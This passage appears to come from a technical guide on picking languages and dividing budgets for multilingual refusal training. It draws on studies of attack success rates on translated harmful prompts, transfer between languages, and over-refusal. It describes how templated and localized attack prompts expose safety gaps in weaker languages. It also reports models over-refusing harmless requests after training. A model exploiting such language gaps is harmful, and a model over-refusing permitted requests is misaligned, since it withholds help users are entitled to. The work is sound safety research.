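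Language B has the higher raw similarity but the smaller gap. In B, translations and unrelated sentences get nearly the same similarity scores, and a retrieval test would match sentence 1 to the wrong translation.

Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, tested the gap on 12 African languages. They used three encoder models, which turn text into vectors for classification and do not write answers. They trained each model on one language at a time for three tasks: finding names in text, labelling parts of speech and classifying sentiment. This gave 816 source-target results.

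Across the nine combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between the gap and transfer averaged 0.41 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The average was 0.40 for sentence retrieval and 0.34 for raw cosine similarity. A developer choosing a source will find it more useful to know how often choosing by the gap gives the right one. The next table gives the range of that rate over the three models, with the rate for random choice in brackets.

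| Task | Best source ranked first | Best source in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 25–50% (9%) | 42–83% (27%) |
| Parts of speech | 27–36% (10%) | 36–55% (30%) |
| Sentiment | 17–33% (20%) | 17–50% (60%) |

For the first two tasks, the gap is clearly better than chance, though it usually misses the best source. For sentiment, in all three models, the best source ranked in the top three less often than it would by chance. Idris and colleagues treat this result as inconclusive because each rate covers only six target languages, and the sentiment data came from Twitter while the gap came from formal text.

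They also found that a gap measured in one model can't be used to predict transfer in another. AfriBERTa had the largest average gap of the three models but transferred worst on the task of finding names. On that task, the correlation between gap and transfer was between 0.37 and 0.60 within each model, but −0.18 when the three models' results were pooled. A developer therefore has to compute the gap in the model it plans to train.

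Another weakness of the formula is that it gives the same value in both directions. In the European matrix, training on English data left far fewer harmful answers in Latvian than training on Latvian data left in English, so a symmetric measure cannot predict both results.

### Ranking sources from ordinary text

Sentence retrieval and the cosine gap both need translated sentences. *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Ebrahimi, Wiemerslage and von der Wense, 2025) describes NN-Rank, a method that works without them. It runs the model on unlabelled text in the target language and in every candidate source language. For each word fragment in the target text, it finds the five source fragments with the most similar internal states and counts each as a vote for its language. The language with the most votes ranks first. For the French word "probablement",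 the five nearest fragments came from Italian, English, Slovenian, Catalan and Portuguese, so each language gained one vote.

NN-Rank beat LangRank, an older method that uses word overlap and linguistic features, by a wide margin on ranking quality. The practical gain was larger when some of the candidates were poor. In part-of-speech labelling with well-resourced datasets, the five sources that NN-Rank recommended gave an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 70.6% for LangRank's five. When the pool also included small datasets, the averages were 73.4% for NN-Rank and 58.7% for LangRank.

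NN-Rank kept 92.8% of its ranking quality with as few as 25 examples in the target language. It works less well for languages that the model represents poorly. Ebrahimi and colleagues think this may matter little, since the model will probably do badly in those languages whatever the source language. But these are often the languages where a developer most needs help. The researchers also tested only encoder models.

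Using a model's internal states to measure how similar languages are is an older idea. *mPLM-Sim* (2023) used similarities from multilingual models to choose source languages and improved transfer by 1 to 2% over linguistic measures. *How to Improve LLMs' Performance on Specific Languages*, by Shi, Zeng and colleagues, extends the idea to choosing fine-tuning languages for large language models. Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, found that similar internal states correlated with better translation. The best predictor of that similarity was how much the languages' training sets contained translations of the same sentences. Two languages can therefore be close in one model and distant in another, depending on each model's training data.

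### Predicting from grammar

Typological databases such as Grambank and the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS) record hundreds of structural features of languages, including whether a language has definite articles and where it puts numerals. Anyone can look these up without running a model.

*Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (Harmsen, Garst and colleagues, 2026) uses these features to predict the ATLAS matrix. ATLAS, by Longpre and colleagues, measures how much pretraining on one language helps a model learn another, and building it took hundreds of pretraining runs. Harmsen and colleagues used the scores for 24 of its languages, or 552 ordered pairs. They fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree splits the pairs step by step according to the two languages' features.

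The table shows how well several predictors did on held-out language pairs. In most rows, one of the two languages was also held out.

| Predictor | New languages in the pair | Correlation with ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 387 grammatical features | One | 0.705 |
| Random forest, 387 grammatical features | Both | 0.405 |
| Random forest, script, family, region and Wikipedia size | One | 0.620 |
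| Script alone | One | 0.138 |
| Overall grammatical similarity | One | 0.037 |

The 0.705 applies to a developer who already has a matrix for 23 languages and wants to add one more. A developer with no transfer results for either language should expect a correlation of about 0.405, which accounts for only about 16% of the variation. Script alone predicts almost nothing here, although pairs that share a script transfer somewhat better on average.

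Even 0.705 is probably too high, because Harmsen and colleagues chose the forest's settings using the same results they report. When they chose the settings separately within each round of training, the correlation fell to 0.58. With settings chosen the same way, the forest that used only script, family, region and Wikipedia size reached a correlation of 0.57, so it isn't clear that the grammatical features added anything.

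One of their checks casts more doubt on the value of the grammatical features. They shuffled the WALS entries among the languages, so that one language might have another's features, and left the Grambank entries in place. The average correlation rose to 0.751, and all ten shuffles gave a higher correlation than the real data. The forest probably uses the features partly to identify each language, which lets it reuse that language's average score from other pairs. This would also explain why the correlation drops so much when both languages are new and there is no average to reuse.

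Incomplete database entries are another problem. Adding Telugu and Thai to the 24 languages raised the correlation for two new languages to 0.508, but including Central Kurdish, for which Grambank has only 8% of the features, lowered it to about zero. Idris and colleagues note that typological databases also cover many African languages poorly.

### Why English leads, and when it doesn't

English has the highest average score as a source in ATLAS, with Hebrew second. Harmsen and colleagues asked how much of this is due to resources. They predicted each language pair's score from both languages' Wikipedia article counts, whether they share a script, and how far apart they are in ancestry and geography. They then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. Marathi and Filipino then ranked highest, and English fell to about ninth.

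Suppose source A has an average score of 0 and a score predicted from its resources of −0.1, while source B has an average of −0.2 and a predicted score of −0.5. A is the better source, but B ranks higher after the adjustment because it exceeds its predicted score by 0.3 and A does so by only 0.1. English has so much text that its predicted score is already high.

The raw ranking is the relevant one for buying refusal data, because the model has already read all that English and refusal training can draw on it. The adjusted ranking would be more useful for deciding which languages to collect more pretraining text in, but it is rough even for that. The resource prediction explained 12% of the variation in the pairs used to fit it and none for new languages. Harmsen and colleagues are confident only that English loses its lead after the adjustment, and they don't recommend Marathi or any other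 language as the best source.

### No distance works for every task

Ng, Rifandi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer*, compared ways of choosing a source across ten tasks. They measured the cost of a wrong choice as performance loss:

loss = 100 × (p_best − p_chosen) / p_best

where p_best is the target language's score with the best source and p_chosen is its score with the source that the method ranked first. If the best source gives 80 and the chosen one gives 60, the loss is 25%.

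The next table shows average losses for the encoder model XLM-R on five of the tests. The combined distance averages six measures: ancestry, grammar, geography, script, vocabulary and Wikipedia size. The trained ranker uses the same six measures but learns from earlier transfer results on the same task.

| Test | Always English | Nearest script | Nearest ancestry | Combined distance | Trained ranker |
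|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics (SIB-200) | 13.0 | 26.9 | 23.9 | 27.9 | 24.9 |
| Topics (Taxi1500) | 44.9 | 59.7 | 63.1 | 29.9 | 10.0 |
| Parts of speech | 24.8 | 27.3 | 22.2 | 15.7 | 19.0 |
| Names (WikiANN) | 21.8 | 18.3 | 18.2 | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| Sentence structure | 35.8 | 43.1 | 32.1 | 27.1 | 23.8 |

Ng and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that the best similarity measure depends on the task, and their results confirm it. Combining several distances makes a bad choice less likely, so they recommend it for tasks without earlier transfer results. They recommend a trained ranker where such results exist. The ranker also nearly removed the difference in loss between high- and low-resource targets, while NN-Rank did much worse on low-resource ones.

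Relying on the task alone to choose a language is risky, because the same method can perform very differently on two topic tests. Always choosing English was the best method on SIB-200, but on Taxi1500 it scored 45% below the achievable score.

In the European matrix, refusal also transferred better from English than from closely related languages, though this might differ in a model that answers more reliably in the user's language.

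### Abusive language, the closest older task

Detecting abusive language is closer to safety than labelling grammar is, because a classifier has to judge what a text means and whether it could hurt someone. *Vicinal Risk Minimization for Few-Shot Cross-lingual Transfer in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) compared transfer from English with five measures of linguistic proximity, including ancestry and syntax. *Language Models Are Polyglots* (2026) used each of eight languages as a source: English, German, Danish, Polish, Russian, Croatian, Japanese and Korean.

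In that experiment, the correlation between grammatical distance and transfer was −0.646 for abusive language, so closer languages transferred better, but only −0.361 for sentiment. The researchers then dropped features one at a time to strengthen the correlation. They reached −0.822 for abusive language, with 53 of the original 169 features, and −0.803 for sentiment. These results are weak evidence about new languages, because the researchers chose the features using the same 28 language pairs they tested them on. With so many features to choose from, some selection will fit 28 pairs well by luck.

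The −0.646 may also reflect differences between the datasets, since each language had a different one. The English texts were about cyberbullying, the Croatian ones were comments on news about migrants and LGBT people, and the Korean ones came from a far-right website. A classifier trained on English may do badly in Korean because the kind of abuse is different. Translated refusal data avoids this problem because the prompts are the same in every language.

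The evidence from other tasks supports using a predictor to draw up a shortlist of source languages. All of these tasks depend on the model representing two languages in similar ways, so a language that the model represents badly is likely to be a poor source for any of them. The evidence doesn't support assuming that a particular correlation will also hold for refusal, or choosing between two sources with similar scores. A tagging model learns its task from the source data, whereas most chat models already refuse in English. The developer needs to know how much the translated data will increase refusal, and none of the tagging, sentiment or pretraining results measures that.

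### Predictors based on refusal itself

A predictor could instead compare the parts of the model that produce refusals. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* measures the overlap between two languages' safety neurons as the number they share divided by the number of distinct neurons in both sets. If each language has 100 safety neurons and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. Strengthening these neurons reduced harmful answers in languages whose safety neurons matched those for English, but worked poorly in languages with a different set. This evidence is about safety, but it comes from editing a model, and training might have different effects.

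The distance between harmful and harmless prompts inside the model might also predict transfer. The developer has to take any such measure from their own model, because results can differ between models. Oppong and colleagues found that the Swahili refusal direction partly matched the English one in Llama but pointed slightly the opposite way in Mistral and Qwen2.5.

Agreement between two languages' safety gradients is the most direct candidate for predicting transfer. Miao and colleagues identify it as a condition for transfer, in addition to shared pathways. A developer could compute one gradient per language from a small set of refusals and compare every pair. For 100 languages, this would take 100 gradients and 4,950 comparisons, but no training runs. The method would still need some refusal data in every language. The mathematics also covers only one small training step, so a developer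 would have to check the predictions against a few training runs before relying on them.

### Testing current refusal directly

The simplest alternative is to translate a small test set and measure how often the model already refuses. With 300 prompts in each of 100 languages, a judge grades 30,000 answers, a hundredth of what the full matrix requires. If 200 of the prompts are harmful and the ASR is 30%, the margin of error is about 6 points, which is precise enough to separate a weak language from a well-protected one. The other 100 prompts can be harmless, to measure over-refusal.

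Bad translations don't seem to explain most of the gap between languages, though they could distort such a test. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.11 to 0.21 between automatic scores of translation quality and safety. When native speakers rated 945 prompt pairs in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, the correlation was 0.05. Machine translation works fairly well for these three languages, so the result may not hold for a language like Igala, and a developer should still have a speaker check the prompts.

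Unlike the other methods, this test measures refusal itself in the model that the developer will train. But it measures only the starting point, and two languages with the same starting rate can respond very differently to training in another language. In the European experiment, the 8B model started with a higher ASR in Polish than in Latvian, but after training on English refusals, Polish was safer. A developer who bought data for the language with the higher starting rate would have chosen Polish, even though English data alone solved most of the problem there.

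One training run can fill much of this gap. Developers usually have English refusal data already, so they can train on it once and repeat the test in all 100 languages, which gives a full row of the matrix. The languages that remain weak could benefit from another source language or from data of their own. Developers need a predictor only at that point, to pick a few candidate sources for those languages and try them in small training runs. In the tests by Idris and colleagues, a shortlist of three contained the best source 36% to 83% of the time on the two tasks where the cosine gap worked, so a shortlist will often miss it.

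## Choosing the languages and dividing the budget

A pilot run on English data gives a developer one row of the transfer matrix, and a run on each additional language adds another. With enough rows, the developer can calculate which languages to buy data in. For the published European matrix, the result is English, perhaps French, and almost nothing else. Training runs on combined data only partly support this result, so the calculation is better for drawing up a shortlist than for committing a whole budget.

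### Adding one language at a time

A greedy algorithm builds the list in small steps:

1. Start with an empty list, or with English if the developer already has English data.
2. For each remaining language, predict how much it would lower the total loss, and divide by its cost.
3. Add the language with the highest result.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out or no language lowers the predicted loss.

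The second step needs predictions for combinations that nobody has trained on. The simplest assumption is that each target gets exactly the protection of its best source on the list. If M(s, t) is the attack success rate (ASR) in target t after training on source s alone, the predicted loss for a list S is

L(S) = Σₜ wₜ · minₛ M(s, t)

where the minimum runs over the sources in S. The algorithm adds the language with the largest value of

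[L(S) − L(S with s added)] / cost of s

This version leaves out the budget formula's over-refusal term. Taking the best source would make little sense for that term, because data that makes a model refuse too much will probably still do so after the developer adds data in another language.

Under the best-source assumption, adding a language later never helps more than adding it earlier would have, because the languages already on the list may protect the same targets. When all languages cost the same, a greedy list of a given length therefore achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the largest reduction in predicted loss possible at that length.

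The guarantee fails when costs differ. Suppose the budget is 10, one language costs 1 and lowers the loss by 2 points, and another costs 10 and lowers it by 15. The algorithm picks the cheaper language first because it lowers the loss more per unit of cost, which leaves 9, too little for the other. With a dozen candidates, a computer can avoid this by checking all 4,096 possible lists. Buying one language at a time still has an advantage, because the developer can retrain after each purchase and measure the loss instead of relying on the prediction.

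### The European matrix worked through

The table applies the algorithm to the 8B matrix from Krasnodębska and colleagues, with equal weights and equal costs.

| Language added | Predicted mean ASR | Reduction in points | Targets that improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.38% | – | – |
| English | 2.52% | 56.86 | All twelve |
| French | 2.01% | 0.51 | French, Slovak, Slovenian, Czech |
| Czech | 1.96% | 0.05 | Czech |
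| German | 1.92% | 0.04 | German |

After the algorithm selects German, adding another language does not lower the prediction further. Latvian and Lithuanian remain the worst-protected targets, at 6.2% and 3.4%, but the algorithm selects no data in either because English data protects each of them better than data in that language does. A high ASR in a language is therefore a reason to test whether data in it would help before deciding whether to buy any.

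Czech and German data aren't worth buying on this evidence. Czech data improves only the Czech result, from 1.85% to 1.24%, which is less than the sampling error of about ±0.9 points on that difference. The German improvement is even smaller. The prediction is also a little too optimistic throughout, because picking the lowest of several noisy rates favours those that were low by luck.

The case for French is stronger. About half of its benefit is in French itself, where the ASR falls from 4.3% to 1.1%. The other half is in Slovak, Slovenian and Czech, where the model trained on French answered in the user's language only 3% to 13% of the time. A developer who needs answers in those languages should discount that half. French would still come second, because it would lower the mean by 0.26 points, compared with 0.10 for Czech at the same stage.

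The worst-case objective gives an even shorter list, containing only English. English alone leaves a maximum ASR of 6.16%, in Latvian. The next-best single source is French, which leaves a maximum of 13.36%, in Italian. The algorithm stops after English because English is already the best source for Latvian, so adding another language doesn't lower the maximum.

The greedy method can also stop too early under this objective. If two target languages are tied at 20% and need different sources, buying only one source doesn't lower the maximum, but buying both does. A developer can avoid this by setting a ceiling, say 5%, and minimising the total percentage points by which languages exceed it.

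### When the languages train together

Krasnodębska and colleagues' 8B runs on mixtures of languages make it possible to test the best-source assumption. The English-only prediction is correct by construction.

| Training data | Predicted mean | Actual mean | Predicted maximum | Actual maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 2.52% | 2.52% | 6.16% | 6.16% |
| Germanic and Romance | 1.97% | 3.20% | 6.16% | 5.67% |
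| All except English | 2.40% | 2.13% | 7.30% | 5.34% |
| All twelve | 1.92% | 3.52% | 6.16% | 9.23% |

The assumption favours the two mixtures that were worst on average. A developer who followed it would have bought data in eleven more languages and ended up with a less safe model than English data alone would have produced.

For the twelve-language mixture, the error was almost entirely in the Slavic and Baltic languages, where the predicted average ASR was 2.7% and the actual average was 6.0%. In the Germanic and Romance languages, the predicted average was 1.2% and the actual average was 1.1%. Slovak had the largest error, with a predicted ASR of 1.9% and an actual ASR of 9.2%.

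One possible cause is interference, in which a training step on one language undoes some of what the model learned from another. This can happen when the two languages' gradients point in opposing directions. Longer training could also have done damage. Every run went through its data three times, so the twelve-language run processed twelve times as many pairs as the English-only run.

Language switching may also contribute. The model answered 62.5% of Slovak prompts in Slovak after training on all twelve languages, compared with 7.6% after training on French, the source language used for the low Slovak prediction. The twelve-language model therefore had to refuse in Slovak much more often. This explanation fits Polish less well. The model answered in Polish about as often after twelve-language training (79.6%) as after English-only training (75.9%), yet its ASR was 5.8% instead of 2.0%.

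The best evidence for interference comes from comparing the mixture of all twelve languages with the one that leaves out English. The two mixtures are nearly the same size, and the models answered in the user's language about equally often. Adding English still raised the average ASR from 2.1% to 3.5% and the Slovak ASR from 3.6% to 9.2%. With only one run of each mixture, chance could account for part of the difference.

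In the 70B model, adding English had the opposite effect, lowering the average ASR from 2.01% to 0.47% with only 9% more data. There is no 70B matrix, but the English-only run and the run on the other eleven languages can stand in for two sources. Taking the lower ASR of the two in each language predicts an average of 1.27%, compared with the actual 0.47% for all twelve languages. Training on all twelve also gave a lower ASR than either run in every language except Slovak. For the 8B model, the same calculation predicts 1.94%, but the actual average was 3.52%.

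Languages therefore seem to have reinforced one another in the larger model and interfered with one another in the smaller one. For a model that answers reliably in the user's language, as the larger one did, the best-source assumption probably underestimates the benefit of adding languages, so the greedy algorithm would stop too soon. The case for wide coverage is even stronger under the worst-case objective. The maximum ASR at 70B was 19.8% with English alone, 8.3% without English and 1.5% with all twelve languages.

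### Five sources against one

Comparisons between languages are hard to interpret when the amount of data changes too. *Budget-Xfer* (Idris, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) avoided this by fixing the total number of training sentences and comparing ways of dividing it. The target languages were Hausa, Yoruba and Swahili, and the tasks were finding names in text and classifying sentiment. The experiments used two encoder models, two budgets per task and three repetitions, for a total of 288 runs.

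One strategy put the whole budget into the source most similar to the target, as measured by the cosine gap. The other three used five sources each:

| Strategy | How it picks sources | How it divides the budget | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single source | Most similar | All to one | 0.472 |
| Top five | Five most similar | In proportion to similarity | 0.577 |
| Diverse five | Similar to the target but not to each other | In proportion to similarity | 0.581 |
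| Random five | At random | Equally | 0.558 |

The scores are for Serengeti, the main model. Five sources scored much higher than one, in large part because the single sources ran out of data. On average, the single-source strategy used only 57% of its budget. The most similar source for Hausa sentiment was Swahili, which had only 1,810 sentences for a budget of 5,000. For Swahili sentiment, where the best source had enough data, the single source gave the highest score of all, 0.553.

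Translation largely removes this limit. A developer with 10,000 English attack prompts can have 10,000 in French as well, so the experiment is weak evidence for spreading refusal data over five languages. Each source in the experiment also brought new sentences, whereas translating the same prompts into five languages adds no new kinds of attack. A developer with a fixed number of translations could cover more attacks by translating different prompts into each language, but this would make it harder to compare languages.

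Idris and colleagues found no significant difference between equal and proportional shares among the same five sources, or between the top five and the diverse five. For finding names, random choice scored 0.684 and 0.686 at the two budgets, compared with 0.660 and 0.666 for the top five. For sentiment, the top five beat random choice by four to eight points. None of these differences was significant, with nine paired results in each comparison.

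The cosine gap may have done poorly on names because the sources it selected were too alike. Four of the five selected for Hausa were Bantu languages, while one random draw included languages from five different branches. But with the second model, AfroXLMR, the top five ranked above random choice for names, so this explanation may not hold generally.

The experiment suggests that a developer shouldn't spend much effort working out each language's exact share of the budget. But neither of the experiment's tasks involves refusal, so it can't show which languages to use for refusal data.

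### How many examples, and in how many languages

The closest thing to direct evidence on how many examples each language needs comes from Zhao and colleagues, who tested 100 to 400 preference pairs per language and found that the benefit of extra pairs soon shrank. *CultureGuard* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the number of languages used to train safety classifiers. In tests across 20 languages, performance rose sharply between two and four training languages, then levelled off up to the maximum of 12. The researchers settled on nine.

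The widest experiment on chat models is by Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They started from 2,000 English attack prompts and replaced the words that made each one harmful with labelled blanks. They then had a model translate these templates and fill the blanks in each language with either harmful words, to make examples the chat model should refuse, or harmless words, to make examples it should answer. One translated template can yield many examples, so each extra example costs less than translating a new prompt.

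The resulting data covers 44 languages. For Apertus-8B, a Swiss open model, it included about 208,000 refusals, an average of roughly 4,700 per language. Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, were trained on a smaller sample, with an average of roughly 840 refusals per language. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still cut Llama's average ASR from 15.9% to 1.7%, while Apertus went from 10.3% to 3.0% with over five times as much data. The models differ in other ways, which limits the comparison, but these results don't suggest that a language needs thousands of refusals.

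Neuwinger and colleagues then trained each model on its own answers with direct preference optimization (DPO) and tested it in 59 languages besides English, 16 of which were held out. The table shows the ASR on translated prompts before and after all the training.

| Model | Trained languages | Held-out languages | Hausa (held out) | Zulu (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 11.1% → 6.9% | 12.4% → 9.7% |
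| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 8.7% → 3.6% | 26.9% → 6.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 19.4% → 6.0% | 16.7% → 3.2% |

Held-out languages did almost as well as trained ones on average. In Apertus, most of the remaining gap comes from Hausa and Zulu, and the other 14 held-out languages average 1.4%. Three African languages in the training data ended close to the rest, with Yoruba falling from 26.7% to 1.2%, Amharic from 31.8% to 1.3% and Swahili from 13.9% to 1.4%. Zulu is a Bantu language like Swahili, but Swahili data did not bring Zulu's rate down to the same level. This suggests that Hausa and Zulu data would have been worth buying for Apertus, while Catalan or Welsh data would have added very little.

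However, refusal data in a language doesn't always help. Olmo's attack success rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1% after training, even though the training data included Amharic. A likely reason is that the model's Amharic was initially too poor to produce harmful answers, and training improved its ability to answer before it learned to refuse.

These results support the rule of thumb that more examples in a language are worth buying only while they lower the loss by more than the same money would in a new language. Suppose 100 more examples in language A would lower the loss by 1 point. Starting language B with 100 examples would lower it by 3 points, but finding reviewers and preparing a test for B costs as much as 150 examples. B then lowers the loss by 1.2 points for the price of 100 examples, so it is the better purchase. If those fixed costs equaled 250 examples, B would give only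 0.9 points and A would be better.

A developer can estimate these gains by training on 100, 200 and 400 examples from the same language and comparing the results. A broader experiment would hold the total at, say, 12,000 refusals and compare one, four and twelve languages in the same model.

### A procedure in five steps

The evidence supports the order of the following steps more than the exact numbers in them. The table shows one way to spend 400 hours of native speakers' time on 60 target languages, at two minutes per item. The quantities are judgements, and a developer should change them as results come in.

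| Step | What people check | Items | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure refusal | 50 test prompts in each of 60 languages | 3,000 | 100 |
| 2. Train a pilot | 200 of 1,000 translated examples in each of 4 languages | 800 | 27 |
| 3. Test held-out languages | 30 answers in each of the 20 weakest languages | 600 | 20 |
| 4. Buy data where the model still fails | All 500 examples in each of 8 languages | 4,000 | 133 |
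| 5. Check over-refusal | 100 look-alike prompts in each of the 12 languages with new data | 1,200 | 40 |
| Held back for a second round | – | – | 80 |

#### Step 1: measure refusal in every affordable language

A developer can't infer how safe a model is in other languages from how safe it is in English. On Neuwinger and colleagues' HarmBench prompts, Olmo-3.1-32B gave no harmful answers in English but had an attack success rate of 13.7% on translated prompts. Llama-3.3-70B was less safe in English than in translation, with rates of 13.0% and 5.3%.

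The test should include several versions of each request. Neuwinger and colleagues found that testing a single version missed roughly half of the templates that could produce a harmful answer. Some versions should also mention local groups, places or events. The local versions didn't succeed more often than generic ones, but they exposed different failures. Fewer than half of the requests that worked in one form also worked in the other.

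Including harmless prompts from the start gives the developer a baseline for step 5. The developer will have to judge how much human checking to do, and languages with poor machine translation will need more of it than Spanish or Korean.

#### Step 2: train a pilot on a few strong sources

English belongs in the pilot because it was the best single source in the 8B matrix and still improved the mixture at 70B. The other sources should be languages in which the model already refuses reliably. MPO copies one language's reward gap to the others, and Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of language matters. Arabic was Llama-3.1-8B's second-safest language, but copying its gap left the model with an average ASR of 17.0%, compared with 6.0% for the English gap. Copying the Bengali gap gave 58.2%, which was worse than no training.

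Using about four new source languages is a judgement, loosely based on *CultureGuard*, where results levelled off after four languages. Picking them from different families and scripts is also a judgement, and it resembles Bansal and Mishra's use of different groups of languages.

The pilot data should also contain harmless prompts with helpful answers. In Neuwinger and colleagues' mix for Apertus, refusals made up 10.5% of the training signal, harmless counterparts 16.0%, and general instructions the rest. Even so, Llama's accuracy on a school mathematics test fell from 84.0% to 68.5% by the end of training, so a developer should test ordinary abilities as well as safety.

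#### Step 3: test the languages left out

The developer now repeats the test from step 1 in all 60 languages, including the 55 that weren't in the pilot. Each language is compared with its own starting rate because, as Hausa and Zulu showed, an average is not enough.

Fine-tuning on multilingual safety prompts may make a model less safe in some languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that after ordinary SFT on such prompts, Qwen3-8B's attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 14.0% to 6.0% in Italian and from 22.2% to 8.9% in Bengali, but rose from 19.7% to 35.9% in Javanese and stayed near 95% in Swahili. On a second test set, Javanese improved slightly and Bengali did not improve. A developer should therefore use at least two test sets before deciding that a language needs its own data.

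People should read a sample of answers in the weakest languages, where automated judges are least reliable. Thirty answers are too few to estimate the attack success rate precisely, but enough to show whether most are unusable.

#### Step 4: spend the rest where the model still fails

The developer should leave out languages in which the model can barely hold a conversation, and start with a few dozen checked examples in each other language where refusal still fails. It should then buy larger sets first for the languages with the greatest expected fall in weighted loss per unit of cost, or for those where refusal is weakest if attackers are the main concern.

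The Apertus results for Yoruba and Amharic suggest that a language's own data can close the gap, though their data was part of a large mixture and both languages may have benefited from the rest of it. The figure of 500 examples per language is a judgement. It lies between the 100 to 400 pairs in Zhao and colleagues' tests and the roughly 840 refusals per language that Neuwinger and colleagues gave Llama.

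The developer should combine the new data with the pilot data in a fresh training run, since the 8B mixtures showed that adding a language can weaken others. If a language that did well earlier gets worse, the developer can remove the latest additions one at a time to find the cause. The 80 hours and some spare computing time are set aside for this.

#### Step 5: check over-refusal in every language

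If almost every example in a new language is a refusal, the model can learn to refuse requests because they are in that language rather than because they are harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes the same risk in safety classifiers, where a non-Latin script alone can raise the unsafe score, and its developers built their multilingual data to prevent this.

English results won't show whether a model over-refuses in other languages. After Neuwinger and colleagues trained Olmo, over-refusal in English stayed at about 10%, but the average across languages rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. In Swahili it rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. Over-refusal can also rise in languages outside the training data, such as Welsh, where Llama's rate rose from 2.9% to 13.3%. Some of these rates are based on few answers. The true rates are probably lower, because human raters agreed only 65% of the time that the prompts were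 harmless.

A very low ASR is another reason to check for over-refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues also tested a public Llama model trained on RefusEU, which has no data in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese. The model's average ASR in those three languages was 0.0%. Refusal may have transferred extremely well, or the model may be refusing nearly everything, since RefusEU contains only refusals. Testing the model on harmless prompts would show whether it refuses those too.

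If over-refusal is too high, the obvious remedy is to add more harmless examples. The DPO stage in Neuwinger and colleagues' training used mostly harmless prompts, and for these it preferred a helpful answer to a refusal. It lowered average over-refusal from 13.4% to 6.3% in Apertus and from 14.1% to 5.3% in Llama, and both models ended with an average ASR of 2% or below. In Olmo, over-refusal fell only from 28.4% to 19.8%, so a developer may need to repeat this step or remove some of the refusal data.
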